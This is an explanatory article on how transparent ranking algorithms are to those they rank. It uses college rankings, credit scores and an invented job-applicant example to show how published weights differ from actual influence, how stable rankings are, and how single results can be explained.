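# Transparency of ranking algorithms to the people they rank

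## What does a ranking algorithm hide from the people it ranks?

A ranking algorithm uses data about people, organisations or things to put them in order. Universities depend on these algorithms for students, job applicants for interviews, borrowers for credit, and drivers and online sellers for customers. The organisation that designs or runs a ranking is its *producer*, and the people or organisations in it are *the ranked*. Producers usually name what they measure but withhold part of the calculation, so a university or an applicant may know their position but be unable to work out how the producer calculated it. Transparency to the ranked depends on how much of the calculation the producer discloses, to whom and in what form.

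Some rankings are ordered lists, and others are scores that put a person in a band, such as a lender's low, medium and high risk. Once the lender has fixed its rule, a borrower's score usually depends only on the borrower's own record, while a place in an ordered list also depends on everyone else in the list.

### Weighted sums and learned rules

The simplest kind of system is the *score-based ranker*, which computes a score for each item by an explicit formula and then sorts. The usual formula is a weighted sum. Let x₁, x₂, … xₙ be one university's values on n factors (its graduation rate, its spending per student and so on), and let w₁, w₂, … wₙ be the *weights*, the numbers by which the producer multiplies those factors. Then

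score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The producer calculates a score for every university and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. Anyone who has the inputs can repeat the calculation, which makes the expression a *closed-form formula*.

In a *learned ranker*, a machine-learning program sets the weights instead of a person. The producer gives the program past cases, such as old applications with a record of who got an interview, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its ranking matches those cases as closely as it can. The resulting rule may be as short as a weighted sum or may contain millions of numbers that no one can read as a formula.

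Producers do not always understand their own rankers. *Rankers, Rankees, & Rankings* (Yuan, Stoyanovich and Dasgupta, 2022), a position paper on who has power over such systems, describes a hiring manager who writes a simple scoring formula. Among some subsets of applicants, the formula may work against the manager's intention or even reverse it. A manager who checks only the top candidates may also be falsely confident in the order further down. A complex learned model makes both problems worse.

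### What "22 percent" leaves out

Publishers of university rankings print long accounts of their methods, but Yuan and colleagues observe that these typically describe factors and percentages, such as 22 percent for graduation and retention, without giving the closed-form formula. They find that the accounts lack detail despite their length, and note that neither the ranked universities nor readers can validate them.

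One example is the annual *Best Colleges* list from the American publisher US News & World Report. *How Reliable are University Rankings?* (2020) reproduces the weights used at the time: 22 percent for graduation and retention, 20 for peer assessment (a survey in which senior administrators rate other colleges), 10 for financial resources, and smaller weights down to 1 percent for the student-faculty ratio. A college could not have computed its score from these weights, even though they add up to 100 percent and look like a formula.

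Graduation rates come in percent, spending in dollars and peer assessment on a five-point scale, so the producer has to *normalise* the raw figures, that is, bring them to a common scale, before adding them up. The choice of scale can decide which college ranks higher. In an invented example with two colleges, the first graduates 92 percent of its students and spends $40,000 on each, while the second graduates 88 percent and spends $60,000. Graduation has a weight of 22 and spending a weight of 10, and the colleges tie on everything else.

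Suppose graduation rates run from 20 to 98 percent and spending runs from $10,000 to $210,000. If the producer rescales each factor so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, the first college's lead of 4 percentage points in graduation is worth 22 × 4/78, or about 1.13 points. The second college's $20,000 lead in spending is worth 10 × 20/200, or 1 point, so the first college wins. The producer could instead divide each factor by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the field spreads around its average. If that is 16 percentage points for graduation and $25,000 for spending, the first college's lead is worth 22 × 4/16, or 5.5 points, and the second's is worth 10 × 20/25, or 8 points, so the second college wins with the same weights and data.

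Under both methods, a college's score depends on every other college's figures. If the richest college in the example cut its spending from $210,000 to $160,000, the second college's lead under the first method would grow to 10 × 20/150, about 1.33 points, and it would overtake the first college even though neither had changed. A college therefore needs the data for all the colleges, or at least the averages and spreads, to compute its own score. Those data are often incomplete. *A critical comparative analysis of five world university rankings* (2016) found that the Shanghai, Times Higher Education and QS rankings showed overall scores only for the first 100, 200 and 400 universities respectively.

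A ranking algorithm can also hide how it handles missing values. Reed College in Oregon stopped supplying data to US News in 1995, but the publisher kept ranking it. According to Reed College's *Students Find Glaring Discrepancy in US News Rankings*, US News placed Reed 169th of 172 colleges on financial resources, although Reed spent $54,566 per student, more than many colleges in the top 50. *A True Lie about Reed College* describes how Reed students rebuilt the ranking from federal data using regression models, which estimate from known results how much each factor contributes. By the college's account, the models predicted other colleges' places with 94 percent accuracy and put Reed at about 38th, where US News had put it 90th. Reed is an interested party, and a model that fits other colleges well does not prove why one college falls outside it. But nobody could have settled the matter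 from the published percentage weights, because they don't show what a ranking's producer enters when a figure is missing.

### What US News publishes now

US News now discloses more about its method than the old example suggests. For the 2026 edition, published in September 2025, UCLA Alumni's *UCLA's no. 2 public school ranking* lists each factor with its weight, down to 0.5 percent for a university's share of papers in the top quarter of journals. US News also explains one of its rules for missing data. In the previous edition, according to The Daily Northwestern (2025), a college that reported too few admission-test scores lost the 5 percent factor for tests, and its graduation rate counted for 21 percent instead of 16. Retention counted for another 5 percent. Together, graduation and retention, which succeeded the old 22 percent, therefore counted for 21 percent at some colleges and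 26 percent at others on the same list.

Readers judge this openness differently depending on what they want from it. Kelchen (2023), who compiles the rival *Washington Monthly* ranking and reads methods to learn a publisher's priorities, praised "a really helpful list of metrics and weights" in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*. Spivey Consulting's *Understanding the U.S. News & World Report Rankings* called an earlier version "simultaneously clear and cloudy", because US News did not publish everything that went into each category and because its scaling made the percentages deceptive. (The next section explains why weights can mislead.) UCLA Alumni quote an account of the scaling that says only that US News converts calculated values "to a standardized scale".

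A producer can also change a calculation without changing the weights. The Boston broadcaster WHDH reported that US News kept its factors and weights for 2026 but began to consider students' credit hours and raised the minimum size of a student cohort. ConsumerAffairs' *US News releases 2026 college rankings with few changes* gives the new minimum as 25 students, up from 20.

The current US News edition, dated 2027, appeared on 22 September 2026. It covers more than 1,700 colleges and uses 17 measures, according to a press summary in MIT News' *The best colleges of 2027 have been revealed*. The American Bazaar's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot after 15 years* (2026) reports that US News dropped graduates' debt and added "Earnings by Major", which compares graduates' pay four years after the degree with that of others in similar subjects. Moody's *How Colleges Spin Rankings Outcomes* (2026) notes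 that peer assessment still counts for 20 percent. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology took first place from Princeton in this edition, and The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot on U.S. News ranking after 15 years* (2026) presents that change alongside the new factor. A list of factors does not show how much of the change the new factor caused.

A year earlier, even a well-staffed university like UCLA, which knew every weight in the ranking, could not say for certain which change had mattered most to its fall. It had dropped from 15th to 17th among national universities and lost first place among public ones to Berkeley, even though its graduation rate had risen from 92 to 93 percent and its retention rate had also risen. UCLA Alumni traced the fall to three measures that had worsened: the number of students per faculty member rose from 19.3 to 20, the graduation gap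 between students with and without Pell grants (federal aid for low-income students) widened from 3.6 to 4.8 points, and the peer score slipped from 4.4 to 4.3. UCLA Alumni concluded that the peer score "may have been the deciding factor".

### Levels of disclosure

Between silence and full publication there are many stopping places. The table puts them in order, with a college ranking as the example.

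| The producer discloses | For example | The ranked can then |
|---|---|---|
| That a ranking exists | A college learns that it is on a list | Ask about it |
| Its purpose | Helping applicants choose a college | Ask whether the list suits that use |
| Its factors | Graduation, spending, reputation | See which of their data count |
| The factors' relative importance | Graduation counts for more than spending | Set rough priorities |
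| Exact weights | Graduation 21 percent, spending 8 percent | Compare the producer's priorities with their own |
| The full formula | Scaling, averages and spreads, rules for missing values | Compute their own score |
| The data | Every college's values | Recompute the whole order |
| The code | The program that the producer ran | Check that the producer did what it described |

*Factor disclosure* means naming the criteria, and sometimes their importance, but not the full calculation. *Formula disclosure* means publishing everything a person needs to recompute a score from its inputs. US News gives exact weights and some of the formula. TIME (2026) begins the method statement for its new college ranking with factor disclosure. It names three pillars (student outcomes, learning environment and attractiveness), whose scores are "then aggregated into a final score".

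Outsiders can get fairly close to a ranking using its factors, weights and public data. *Modeling and Simulating U.S. News & World Report College Rankings* (AlQatami, 2021) predicted the 2020 positions of the top 40 institutions to within about four places, though that margin of error is still larger than UCLA's two-place fall.

Producers need not reach the levels in order, and a high level is not always informative by itself. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) make this point in *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* about the code of recommender systems, which choose the posts or products that a user sees. Code explains little without data on how people behave on the platform. Even if the code gives a heavy weight to one type of content, users may not see much of it, because that also depends on how much of it other users produce.

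The levels all concern the system, and a producer can describe its system without explaining any one person's result, or do the reverse. Stray and colleagues distinguish system-level documentation from user-specific documentation, such as Facebook's "Why am I seeing this post?". Their users are the people who see a ranking, but the distinction also applies to the people being ranked. A lender may tell a borrower that high card balances lowered the score and reveal nothing else about its model. US News publishes its weights, but UCLA had to write its own explanation of its ranking.

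A producer may also choose to publish to everyone, inform only the people it ranks, or open its records to an auditor who must keep them confidential. Stray and colleagues argue that a well-run audit could bring most of the benefits of open code and data while keeping both private. The people ranked would then rely on the auditor's word and choice of questions. Stray and colleagues also expect legally required audits to miss some of what outsiders care about.

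### Why the ranked ask and why producers refuse

The most basic use of information about a ranking is to check the data behind it. Borrowers want to know whether the lender has recorded their debts correctly, and readers of a college ranking may want to test what a college has reported about itself, as *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* did. According to Marquette University's *Marquette ranked 86th nationally in latest U.S. News Best Colleges rankings* (2023), US News has since 2023 used only factor data that can be confirmed in a public source. This makes such checks easier, though a peer survey hardly meets that standard. Contesting a result takes more information. Reed needed to know how the publisher had treated its missing figures, and a university that US News left out over a data dispute would need to know what went wrong at a stage that Yuan and colleagues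 describe as opaque.

Others want to improve, so they need to know which changes would raise their rank. AlQatami identified the five measures with the most potential for Macalester College in Minnesota, including alumni giving, spending per student and the share of small classes. Still others want to judge the values that the producer has built into the ranking. New College of Florida ranked 76th among liberal arts colleges before a political overhaul in 2023 and 150th in the latest edition. Moody reports that its spokesperson blamed the "subjective peer assessment" in the method. The complaint is self-serving, but it is about values, and the college could make it because US News publishes that factor and its weight. Job applicants seldom have as much information. Universities can at least make educated guesses about which data affect their position, as Yuan and colleagues point out, but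 applicants often cannot see the ranker at all.

Producers of rankings give three main reasons for withholding information. The first is *gaming*: those being ranked may improve their scores without improving the quality the scores are meant to measure, as universities have done. The second is trade secrecy, since a rival could copy a published formula that was expensive to develop. The third is other people's privacy, because recomputing a ranking requires everyone's data. This objection is much stronger for a list of job applicants or borrowers than for a list of colleges, where it has little force. Stray and colleagues accept that all three concerns can be legitimate. On privacy, they note that until 2015 Facebook let outside developers collect the profile data of a user's friends without the friends' consent. They also suspect that much of the platforms' resistance comes from a wish to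 avoid embarrassment, and they cite executives at Meta, Facebook's parent company, who worried about "giving away too much" after outsiders had found unflattering data.

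## Do published weights show what decides a position?

UCLA knew every weight in the US News ranking and still had to guess why it had fallen. US News had not published its whole calculation, but the complete formula would have solved only part of the problem. Stoyanovich, a computer scientist, and Goodman, a law professor, made this argument in a 2016 blog post. They call the disclosure of a ranker's rules *syntactic transparency*. In their view, it doesn't let people understand the results even when the data are public, because a position depends on both the formula and the data.

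They describe four sources of opacity. Positions are relative, so a computer science department with a score of 10.5 cannot tell whether that is high until it sees the other departments' scores. A factor's weight does not determine its effect on the order. When scores are nearly tied, the order among them is close to arbitrary. A small change in the weights can reshuffle the list.

Stoyanovich and Goodman also list four harms. Those who are ranked cannot be confident that the producer has treated them like others in a similar situation. The public cannot judge the producer's idea of quality built into the formula. Rankings with a public function, such as allocating donated organs, lose legitimacy if people cannot interpret the results. Nobody can tell whether a ranking was a suitable way to present the data.

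### Weight and influence

Suppose an employer rates applicants out of 100 on a test, on their experience and on a referral from a current employee, and publishes the whole formula:

score = 0.5 × test + 0.3 × experience + 0.2 × referral

Five people apply. The table gives their ratings, with the points that each rating adds to the score in brackets.

| Applicant | Test | Experience | Referral | Score |
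|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 (41) | 60 (18) | 90 (18) | 77 |
| B | 84 (42) | 70 (21) | 40 (8) | 71 |
| C | 80 (40) | 50 (15) | 70 (14) | 69 |
| D | 85 (42.5) | 55 (16.5) | 20 (4) | 63 |
| E | 83 (41.5) | 40 (12) | 10 (2) | 55.5 |

The test separates the applicants less than experience or the referral does, although anyone who reads the formula will expect it to matter most. The test results run only from 80 to 85, which makes a difference of at most 2.5 points, compared with up to 9 for experience and up to 16 for the referral. D has the best test result but comes fourth, one place below C, who has the worst.

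A factor's *influence* is how much it changes the scores or positions in a given set of items. Influence can differ between sets even when the weight stays the same. If next month's applicants have test results between 40 and 95, the test will separate them by up to 27.5 points.

The employer could try to fix this by rescaling each factor to run from 0 to 1, as in the earlier college example. The order would then be B, D, A, E, C, with A dropping from clear winner to third. A gap of 5 points on the test would count for more than a gap of 80 points on the referral, which the employer may not want either.

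Stoyanovich and Goodman give a similar example, an imagined formula for ranking real computer science departments. It gives a weight of 0.5 to students' average score on the GRE (an admission test for graduate study), 0.3 to publications and 0.2 to the number of faculty. GRE scores do little to separate the departments at the top and bottom of their table, which all average between 772 and 800. The number of faculty has the smallest weight but would separate the top departments the most, because it varies widely, from 122 at Carnegie Mellon to fewer than 20 at most of the lowest departments. Large departments also publish more, so the formula in effect counts size twice.

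A factor can affect a ranking even if it has no weight in the formula. CSRankings, for example, counts publications and does not include department size in its formula. In *Revealing Algorithmic Rankers*, Stoyanovich, Miklau and Goodman (2016) fitted a new scoring function to the CSRankings scores using outside data about the departments. The number of faculty received a coefficient of 1.02 and the next factor only 0.05, so they concluded that CSRankings ranks largely by size. Like other weights, these coefficients can be compared this way only if the factors share a common scale.

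### A measure of influence

A producer can measure influence directly. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, proposed using the share of the variance in scores that one factor explains:

influence of x = Var(E[y|x]) / Var(y)

Here y is the score, x is the factor, Var is the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and E[y|x] is the average score of the items that have a given value of x. The producer estimates the average score at each value of the factor, calculates the variance of those averages, and divides it by the variance of all the scores. The measure is 0 if the average score is the same at every value of the factor, and 1 if the factor alone determines the score. Paruolo and colleagues interpret it as the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if one could hold the factor constant. When the average score rises or falls with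 the factor in a straight line, the measure equals the square of the correlation between the score and the factor.

For the five applicants, the straight-line version gives 0.10 for the test, 0.55 for experience and 0.80 for the referral. Five people are too few for a serious estimate, but they show how the measure works. The values add up to more than 1 because the factors overlap. Applicants with strong referrals also tend to have more experience. The measure also does not show whether a relationship is positive or negative. The test's 0.10 comes from a negative one, since applicants in this group with better test results tend to have lower scores.

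Even when factors are on a common scale, their weights do not measure their influence, because correlations between factors also matter. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights and equal variances. Publications are uncorrelated with the other two factors, but teaching and administration have a correlation of ρ. Publications then explain 1/(3 + 2ρ) of the variance in scores, while teaching and administration each explain (1 + ρ)²/(3 + 2ρ). If ρ is 0.7, publications explain 0.23 of the variance and the other two factors each explain 0.66, almost three times as much, despite the equal weights.

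### Two university rankings

Paruolo and colleagues applied their measure to the 2008 editions of the Shanghai ranking and the Times Higher Education Supplement (THES) ranking. To make the results easier to compare with the weights, the last column below rescales them so that each ranking's values add up to 1, apart from rounding.

| Factor | Weight | Variance explained | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
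| **Shanghai** | | | |
| Alumni with Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Staff with Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Highly cited researchers | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Articles in *Nature* and *Science* | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Articles in two citation indexes | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Performance per staff member | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| **THES** | | | |
| Survey of academics | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
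| Survey of employers | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Ratio of teachers to students | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Citations per faculty member | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| International staff | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| International students | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

In the Shanghai ranking, the factors with a weight of 0.20 had only slightly more influence than those with a weight of 0.10. Performance per staff member, weighted 0.10, had more influence than two of the factors weighted 0.20. The six factors are strongly correlated (0.68 on average), so each would put the universities in a similar order. In the THES ranking, the two surveys had a combined weight of 0.50 but a rescaled influence of about 0.61. The teacher-student ratio, which was meant to capture teaching, had less than half the influence implied by its weight.

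Part of the mismatch comes from measuring influence by variance, which rises with the square of a weight. Two uncorrelated factors on a common scale, with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, would have influences in the ratio of 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. But this cannot explain a difference between factors of equal weight. Citations and the teacher-student ratio both had a weight of 0.20 in the THES ranking, and citations explained nearly twice as much of the variance. Nor does it explain the employer survey, which had a quarter of the academic survey's weight but two-thirds of its influence, when squaring the weights would predict a sixteenth.

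The gap between weight and influence was wider in the 2009 Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries. Its four factors had weights of 11 to 33 percent, but each on its own explained roughly 80 percent of the variance in countries' scores. Paruolo and colleagues call weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic".

*UniRank* (2026) lists the same weights for the 2025 Shanghai ranking as in 2008. Each factor's influence may still have changed, because it depends on each year's data.

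### Can a producer correct the weights?

A producer could try to choose weights that give each factor its intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues calculated those weights for five indices. In four of the five, including both university rankings, at least one weight would have to be negative. A university would then lose points by improving on that factor, which would be hard for a producer to defend.

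Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, propose a similar correction for composite scores in general. In a simulation with five factors, they gave two factors twice the weight of the others, which should have made their share of the variance four times as large. This happened when the correlations between factors were about the same, but not when they varied widely. The correction restored the four-to-one ratio. It multiplies the intended weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix, as Paruolo and colleagues did, so it can also produce negative weights. The corrected weights differ from the intended ones, so a producer that used them would need to publish both sets.

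### Near-ties

In the applicant example, A leads B by 6 points and B leads C by 2, but the list shows only their order. The same happens in real rankings. In the version of CSRankings that Stoyanovich and Goodman examined, Carnegie Mellon led with 18.3 against 15 for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, while fifth and sixth place were 0.2 apart. From 16th to 48th place, adjacent ranks were usually 0.1 apart and never more than 0.3.

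Campbell and Moskovitch studied how easily such gaps close in *Local Stability of Rankings* (2026). They keep the formula fixed and change one item's data within a range the user considers reasonable. The item's *local stability* is roughly the share of that range in which it stays within a chosen number of places of its original position. In their version of CSRankings, Georgia Tech was fifth with 11.58 and Stanford sixth with 11.56. If Georgia Tech's adjusted publication count in computer systems had been one lower, it would have ranked eighth.

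Other positions on the list were much more stable. No reasonable change moved Carnegie Mellon from first place or the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign from second, and the top ten departments all stayed within five places of their original positions. Campbell and Moskovitch call a group of departments with close scores a *dense region* and suggest that a student choosing among them could reasonably give more weight to location or programme fit.

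Some producers already take near-ties into account. QS explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its rankings switch from individual positions to bands such as 101–150 when differences in performance become too small to rank universities individually in a fair way. In an article for universities, QS warns that very small differences in score can separate large numbers of institutions, and suggests that changes in a university's score and percentile are often more informative than its position. Campbell and Moskovitch cite the US National Research Council, which gave each doctoral programme a range of possible ranks to reflect uncertainty in its data.

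### Small changes in the weights

Near-ties also make a ranking sensitive to the producer's choice of weights. If the employer moved 5 percentage points of weight from experience to the referral, B would score 69.5 and C would score 70. A, D and E would keep their places, but if the employer interviewed two people, C would get the second interview instead of B. D's place below C is less sensitive to the weights. D beats C on the test and experience, and ranks lower only because of the referral. However the employer divided the remaining weight between the test and experience, D would pass C only if the referral's weight fell below about 9 percent.

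Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2018), in *On Obtaining Stable Rankings*, turned this idea into a measure for a whole list. They define a ranking's *stability* as the share of all possible sets of non-negative weights that produce it. If the share is small, a reader may suspect that the producer chose the weights to get a particular result, although this does not prove it.

One test of the stability measure used CSMetrics, which ranks computer science institutions by the citations they have received and the citations they are predicted to receive. The score is M^α × P^(1−α), where M is measured citations and P is predicted citations. Taking logarithms turns it into a weighted sum, so α acts as the weight on measured citations. The website's default α was 0.3. As α runs from 0 to 1, the top 100 institutions can appear in 336 orders. The published order had a stability of 0.0032, about what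 it would have if all 336 orders were equally likely, and 107 other orders were more stable.

In the most stable order, with α at 0.608, Cornell moved from 11th to 10th, replacing the University of Toronto, and Northeastern University rose from 40th to 35th. Only about 2 percent of the possible weightings produced that order, and it required twice as much emphasis on measured citations. A producer who believed predicted citations mattered more would have had good reason to reject it. Asudeh and colleagues therefore let the producer set limits on acceptable weights before looking for a stable order.

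They also examined FIFA's ranking of men's national football teams, which the sport's governing body used at the time for purposes including seeding the 2018 World Cup. FIFA multiplied each team's results from the latest four years by 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Even among the orders produced by weights very close to these, the published order was not one of the 100 most stable. It placed Tunisia above Mexico, while the most stable order placed Mexico above Tunisia.

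This test is very strict because it treats a swap of two teams near the bottom as a completely different ranking. With a hundred items, almost any list will look unstable. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, therefore give partial credit for similar orders. The user chooses how to measure the distance d between two rankings, and the measure can count changes near the top more heavily. Each alternative order scores e^(−d), so an identical order scores 1 and a very different one scores close to 0. The stability of the published order is the average score across all acceptable weightings.

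The distance measure used to compare rankings can completely change how stable a ranking appears. Chen and Jagadish ranked 30 universities on eight equally weighted factors and compared that order with the orders produced by two million random weightings. Only ten weightings matched it exactly, a stability of 0.000005. With a distance measure that emphasised the leading positions, the stability of the same ranking was 0.9933. All five leading universities stayed in the top five in 69 percent of the random weightings, and at least four did in 98 percent.

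Chen and Jagadish also took 500 universities from QS data, gave the factors equal weights instead of QS's own, and then made small changes to the equal weights. Only 7 percent of the changes left exactly the same universities in the top 100, but on average 98.36 of the original 100 remained. That is stable for a reader who wants a list of good universities, but it may not be for a university in 99th place, because the one or two universities that drop out are likely to be near the boundary.

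Some producers now publish such tests themselves. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which ranks countries and other jurisdictions by how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, reports the effect of moving its two largest weights by 5 percentage points. The new rankings had correlations above 0.99 with the original, and the top two and bottom two places never changed. But individual jurisdictions can move several places even when the correlation is high. When a geometric average, which penalises uneven results, replaced the ordinary one, the correlation was still 0.982, but Italy fell from 24th to 29th.

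The audit in the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) compared its weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 with equal weights, and also tried other structures and averaging methods. The results for a few countries, mainly in the middle of the list, were sensitive to these changes. The index's producers say that this should not count as a weakness. That may be fair for the index as a whole, but a country in the middle still needs to know whether its own result is sensitive.

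According to *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), the simplest transparent method of combining factors is enough when the factors mostly rise together and the order is stable, because the choice of method then matters less. If the order is sensitive to the method, the producer should ask whether a single score is justified and publish the separate factors beside it. The review illustrates this with ten fictitious countries, so it does not show how large the effects are in real rankings.

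### What weights do show

Published weights are still useful because they show how important the producer considers each factor. Chen and Jagadish point out that this is a judgement and does not come from the data. In the applicant example, the employer has decided that one point on the test is worth 2.5 points on the referral. Regardless of how much influence the referral had this month, an applicant may object that referrals favour people who already know someone at the company, much as New College of Florida objected to peer assessment.

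Times Higher Education's *Same insights, less noise* accepts that there is no single best university and that institutions with different missions should have different metrics. It considers a variety of rankings healthy as long as users look carefully at the methodology. Those users need to see the weights, which are an important part of it.

When the ratings enter the formula directly, the weights also give the exact effect of a small change. D needs 6 more points overall to match C, which would take 12 more points on the test or 30 more on the referral. Improving the referral looks more realistic, even though it takes more points, because 30 more would bring D's referral rating to 50, close to the group's average of 46. Adding 12 points to D's test result would bring it to 97, far above anyone else's. D needs to know the spread of each factor, as well as its weight, to make this comparison.

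A value judgement in the weights may not have the effect the producer intended. Someone who cared about teaching could have approved of the 20 percent weight that the THES ranking gave to the teacher-student ratio without knowing how little the ratio affected the scores. Paruolo and colleagues quote a 2009 report by the economist Joseph Stiglitz and others on measuring social progress. It found that producers often present their weights very openly, but that the weights' "normative implications are seldom made explicit or justified".

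### What makes a weight informative

Paruolo and colleagues recommend that producers stop presenting weights as measures of importance and instead tell users the influence of each factor. Those being ranked can interpret a weight much better if the producer also publishes four facts about the items on the list.

| Further fact | What the ranked can learn | In the applicant example |
|---|---|---|
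| Spread of each factor | How far the factor can separate them from others | The test separates applicants by up to 2.5 points, experience by 9 and the referral by 16 |
| Correlations | Which factors reinforce or offset each other | Applicants with better test results tend to have weaker referrals |
| Score gaps | How close they are to their neighbours | A leads B by 6 points, but B leads C by only 2 |
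| Stability | Whether other reasonable weights would move them | Moving 5 percentage points from experience to the referral puts C above B |

Stoyanovich and Goodman's proposed Ranking Facts label, described in the next section, would briefly summarize several of these facts. Stability is most useful to those being ranked if the producer reports it for each position, since an average over the whole list can hide the few members that change position.

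The factor with the most influence across a group may not explain one person's place, even when all these facts are known. Paruolo and colleagues make the same point about countries. Among the five applicants, the referral has the most influence. C has the second-best referral but ranks below B, because C's 6-point lead on the referral is smaller than B's combined 8-point lead on the test and experience.

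## How can one person's position be explained without the formula?

The employer in the applicant example could explain to C, without publishing its formula, why a strong referral was not enough for second place. Explanations of a single result take several forms, and the table shows what each might look like for C.

| Form | What C would learn |
|---|---|
| Position and gap | Third of five, 2 points behind second place |
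| Reason codes | Too little experience; test result too low |
| Counterfactual | 11 more points on the referral would have meant second place |
| Simulator | The new score for any rating that C types in |
| Contributions | Against the average applicant: test −1.4, experience −1.5, referral +4.8 |

### Positions, percentiles and gaps

The easiest explanation to produce is a fuller statement of the result, because the producer only has to sort and subtract scores. C learns little from a score of 69 alone. If C also knows that B is 2 points ahead and D is 6 behind, C can see that second place was within reach and fourth was not close. In a large group, a percentile (the share of people with a lower score) gives a similar sense of standing.

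Score gaps are more useful than percentiles where scores bunch together, as they do in the middle of CSRankings. Percentiles also depend on the comparison group. A borrower who looks average among all consumers may be near the bottom of the applicants for a particular mortgage, and that borrower most needs to know how far their score is from the lender's cut-off.

None of these figures shows C what to work on. In a short list they also reveal other people's scores, since C can add 2 to 69 to get B's.

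### Reason codes

*Reason codes* are a short list of the factors that most lowered one person's score. They are common in US credit scoring, where the law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. A borrower typically sees up to four reasons, such as high card balances relative to the limits, a recent missed payment or a short credit history, with the most damaging first.

A traditional credit scorecard uses a table to assign points for each factor. To choose the reason codes, a program compares the borrower's points on each factor with a reference value and lists the factors with the largest shortfalls. The reference value may be the maximum number of points, the average for all applicants, or the average for applicants who only just passed. US regulatory guidance describes both averages and accepts other methods that give similar results.

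The codes can change depending on what an applicant is compared with. Compared with the average applicant, C loses 1.5 points on experience and 1.4 on the test, but gains on the referral. Compared with the best rating in the group on each factor, C loses 6 points on experience, 4 on the referral and 2.5 on the test. The referral would be C's second weakness under the second method, even though only A had a better referral and C's referral is the only reason C scored above average.

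Reason codes also leave out amounts. C would see experience listed before the test but would not learn that the two shortfalls are almost equal, or how much more of either would have been enough. When the reference is the maximum, even a borrower with an excellent score gets codes, because hardly anyone earns full points on everything.

FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit scores, publishes percentages for five categories of data:

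| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| Payment history | 35 percent |
| Amounts owed | 30 percent |
| Length of credit history | 15 percent |
| New credit | 10 percent |
| Credit mix | 10 percent |

FICO's category percentages are a form of factor disclosure and do not explain any individual's score. They describe how important each category is for the general population, and FICO cautions that this importance varies with a person's record. For example, a borrower who has never missed a payment has little left to gain from payment history, the largest category at 35 percent. Borrowers also cannot use that percentage to calculate how much payment history adds to their own scores, because FICO does not publish the points that a given payment history earns.

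### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in a person's data would have changed the result. C was 2 points behind B. Dividing that gap by each weight shows that, if B's score stayed the same, C would have needed more than 4 extra points on the test, about 7 on experience or more than 10 on the referral to overtake B. C can use these figures without knowing the weights, but anyone who has all three can work out the ratios between the weights.

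With a learned ranker there may be no weight to divide by, so a program searches through altered versions of the person's record. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed counterfactuals as explanations of automated decisions in 2017, described the search as minimising

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's record, x′ is an altered record, f is the model, y′ is the target result and d is the distance between the two records. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The program raises λ until the result is close enough to the target, which gives the smallest change that works.

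Which change is smallest depends on how the producer measures distance. In raw points, the smallest change for C is just over 4 points on the test. But 4 points on the test is 2.3 standard deviations, while 10 points on the referral is a third of one, so a program that adjusts for spread would recommend the referral. Both answers are correct, but they would lead C to act differently.

The search also treats every factor as a number that a person can edit. C might need a year to earn seven more points of experience, and the employer would have filled the job long before then. A producer can exclude factors that nobody can change, such as age, and limit others, but it still has to guess what is possible for a particular person. For example, C may not know anyone at the company who could write a better referral.

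Even a feasible change may not have the predicted effect, because a counterfactual describes only how the ranker responds to data. A person's actions often change several factors at once, and a calculation that changes one number and holds the rest fixed misses this. A borrower who pays off a credit card and closes the account reduces the debt but also loses that card's limit, so balances on the other cards take up a larger share of the total credit limit. An applicant who takes on more work to gain experience has less time to prepare for the test.

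A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better applicant, either. If C persuades a friend at the company to write a warmer referral, C's score will rise, but C won't be any better at the job. The counterfactual is the same whether C meets it by improving or by gaming the ranking.

### Simulators

A simulator lets people choose for themselves which change to test. Several US credit-score services offer one. The borrower selects an action, such as paying off a card or applying for a loan, and the program applies it to a copy of the borrower's record and estimates the new score. Borrowers can compare plans and check which actions would lower their score, which a counterfactual aimed at a better result does not show.

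A score simulator's estimate usually assumes that the rest of the borrower's record stays the same. The borrower can test only the actions the simulator offers, and a lender may use a different version of the score. Unlimited trials would also give outsiders data they could use to reconstruct the model.

A simulator for an ordered list also needs everyone else's data. AlQatami's model of the US News ranking could show Macalester College the effect of more alumni giving because US colleges publish most of their figures. An employer could build the same tool for job applicants, but it would compare C's hypothetical record with a fixed copy of the other four applicants' records.

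### Promises about score and rank

If the employer keeps its formula, 11 more points on the referral will bring C's score to 71.2 whatever the others do, but whether that puts C in second place depends on their scores too. If B gains 5 points on experience in the meantime, for example, B's score rises to 72.5, and C needs more than 17.5 extra points on the referral instead of more than 10.

Advice about rank can also fail when several people follow it. The employer could truthfully tell D that more than 40 extra points on the referral would have been enough to pass B. If C then gains 11 points and D gains 45, both pass B, but D's score of 72 keeps C in third place. A lender with a fixed cut-off can promise every borrower that a given improvement will be enough, but an employer with only two interviews to offer cannot keep that promise to every applicant.

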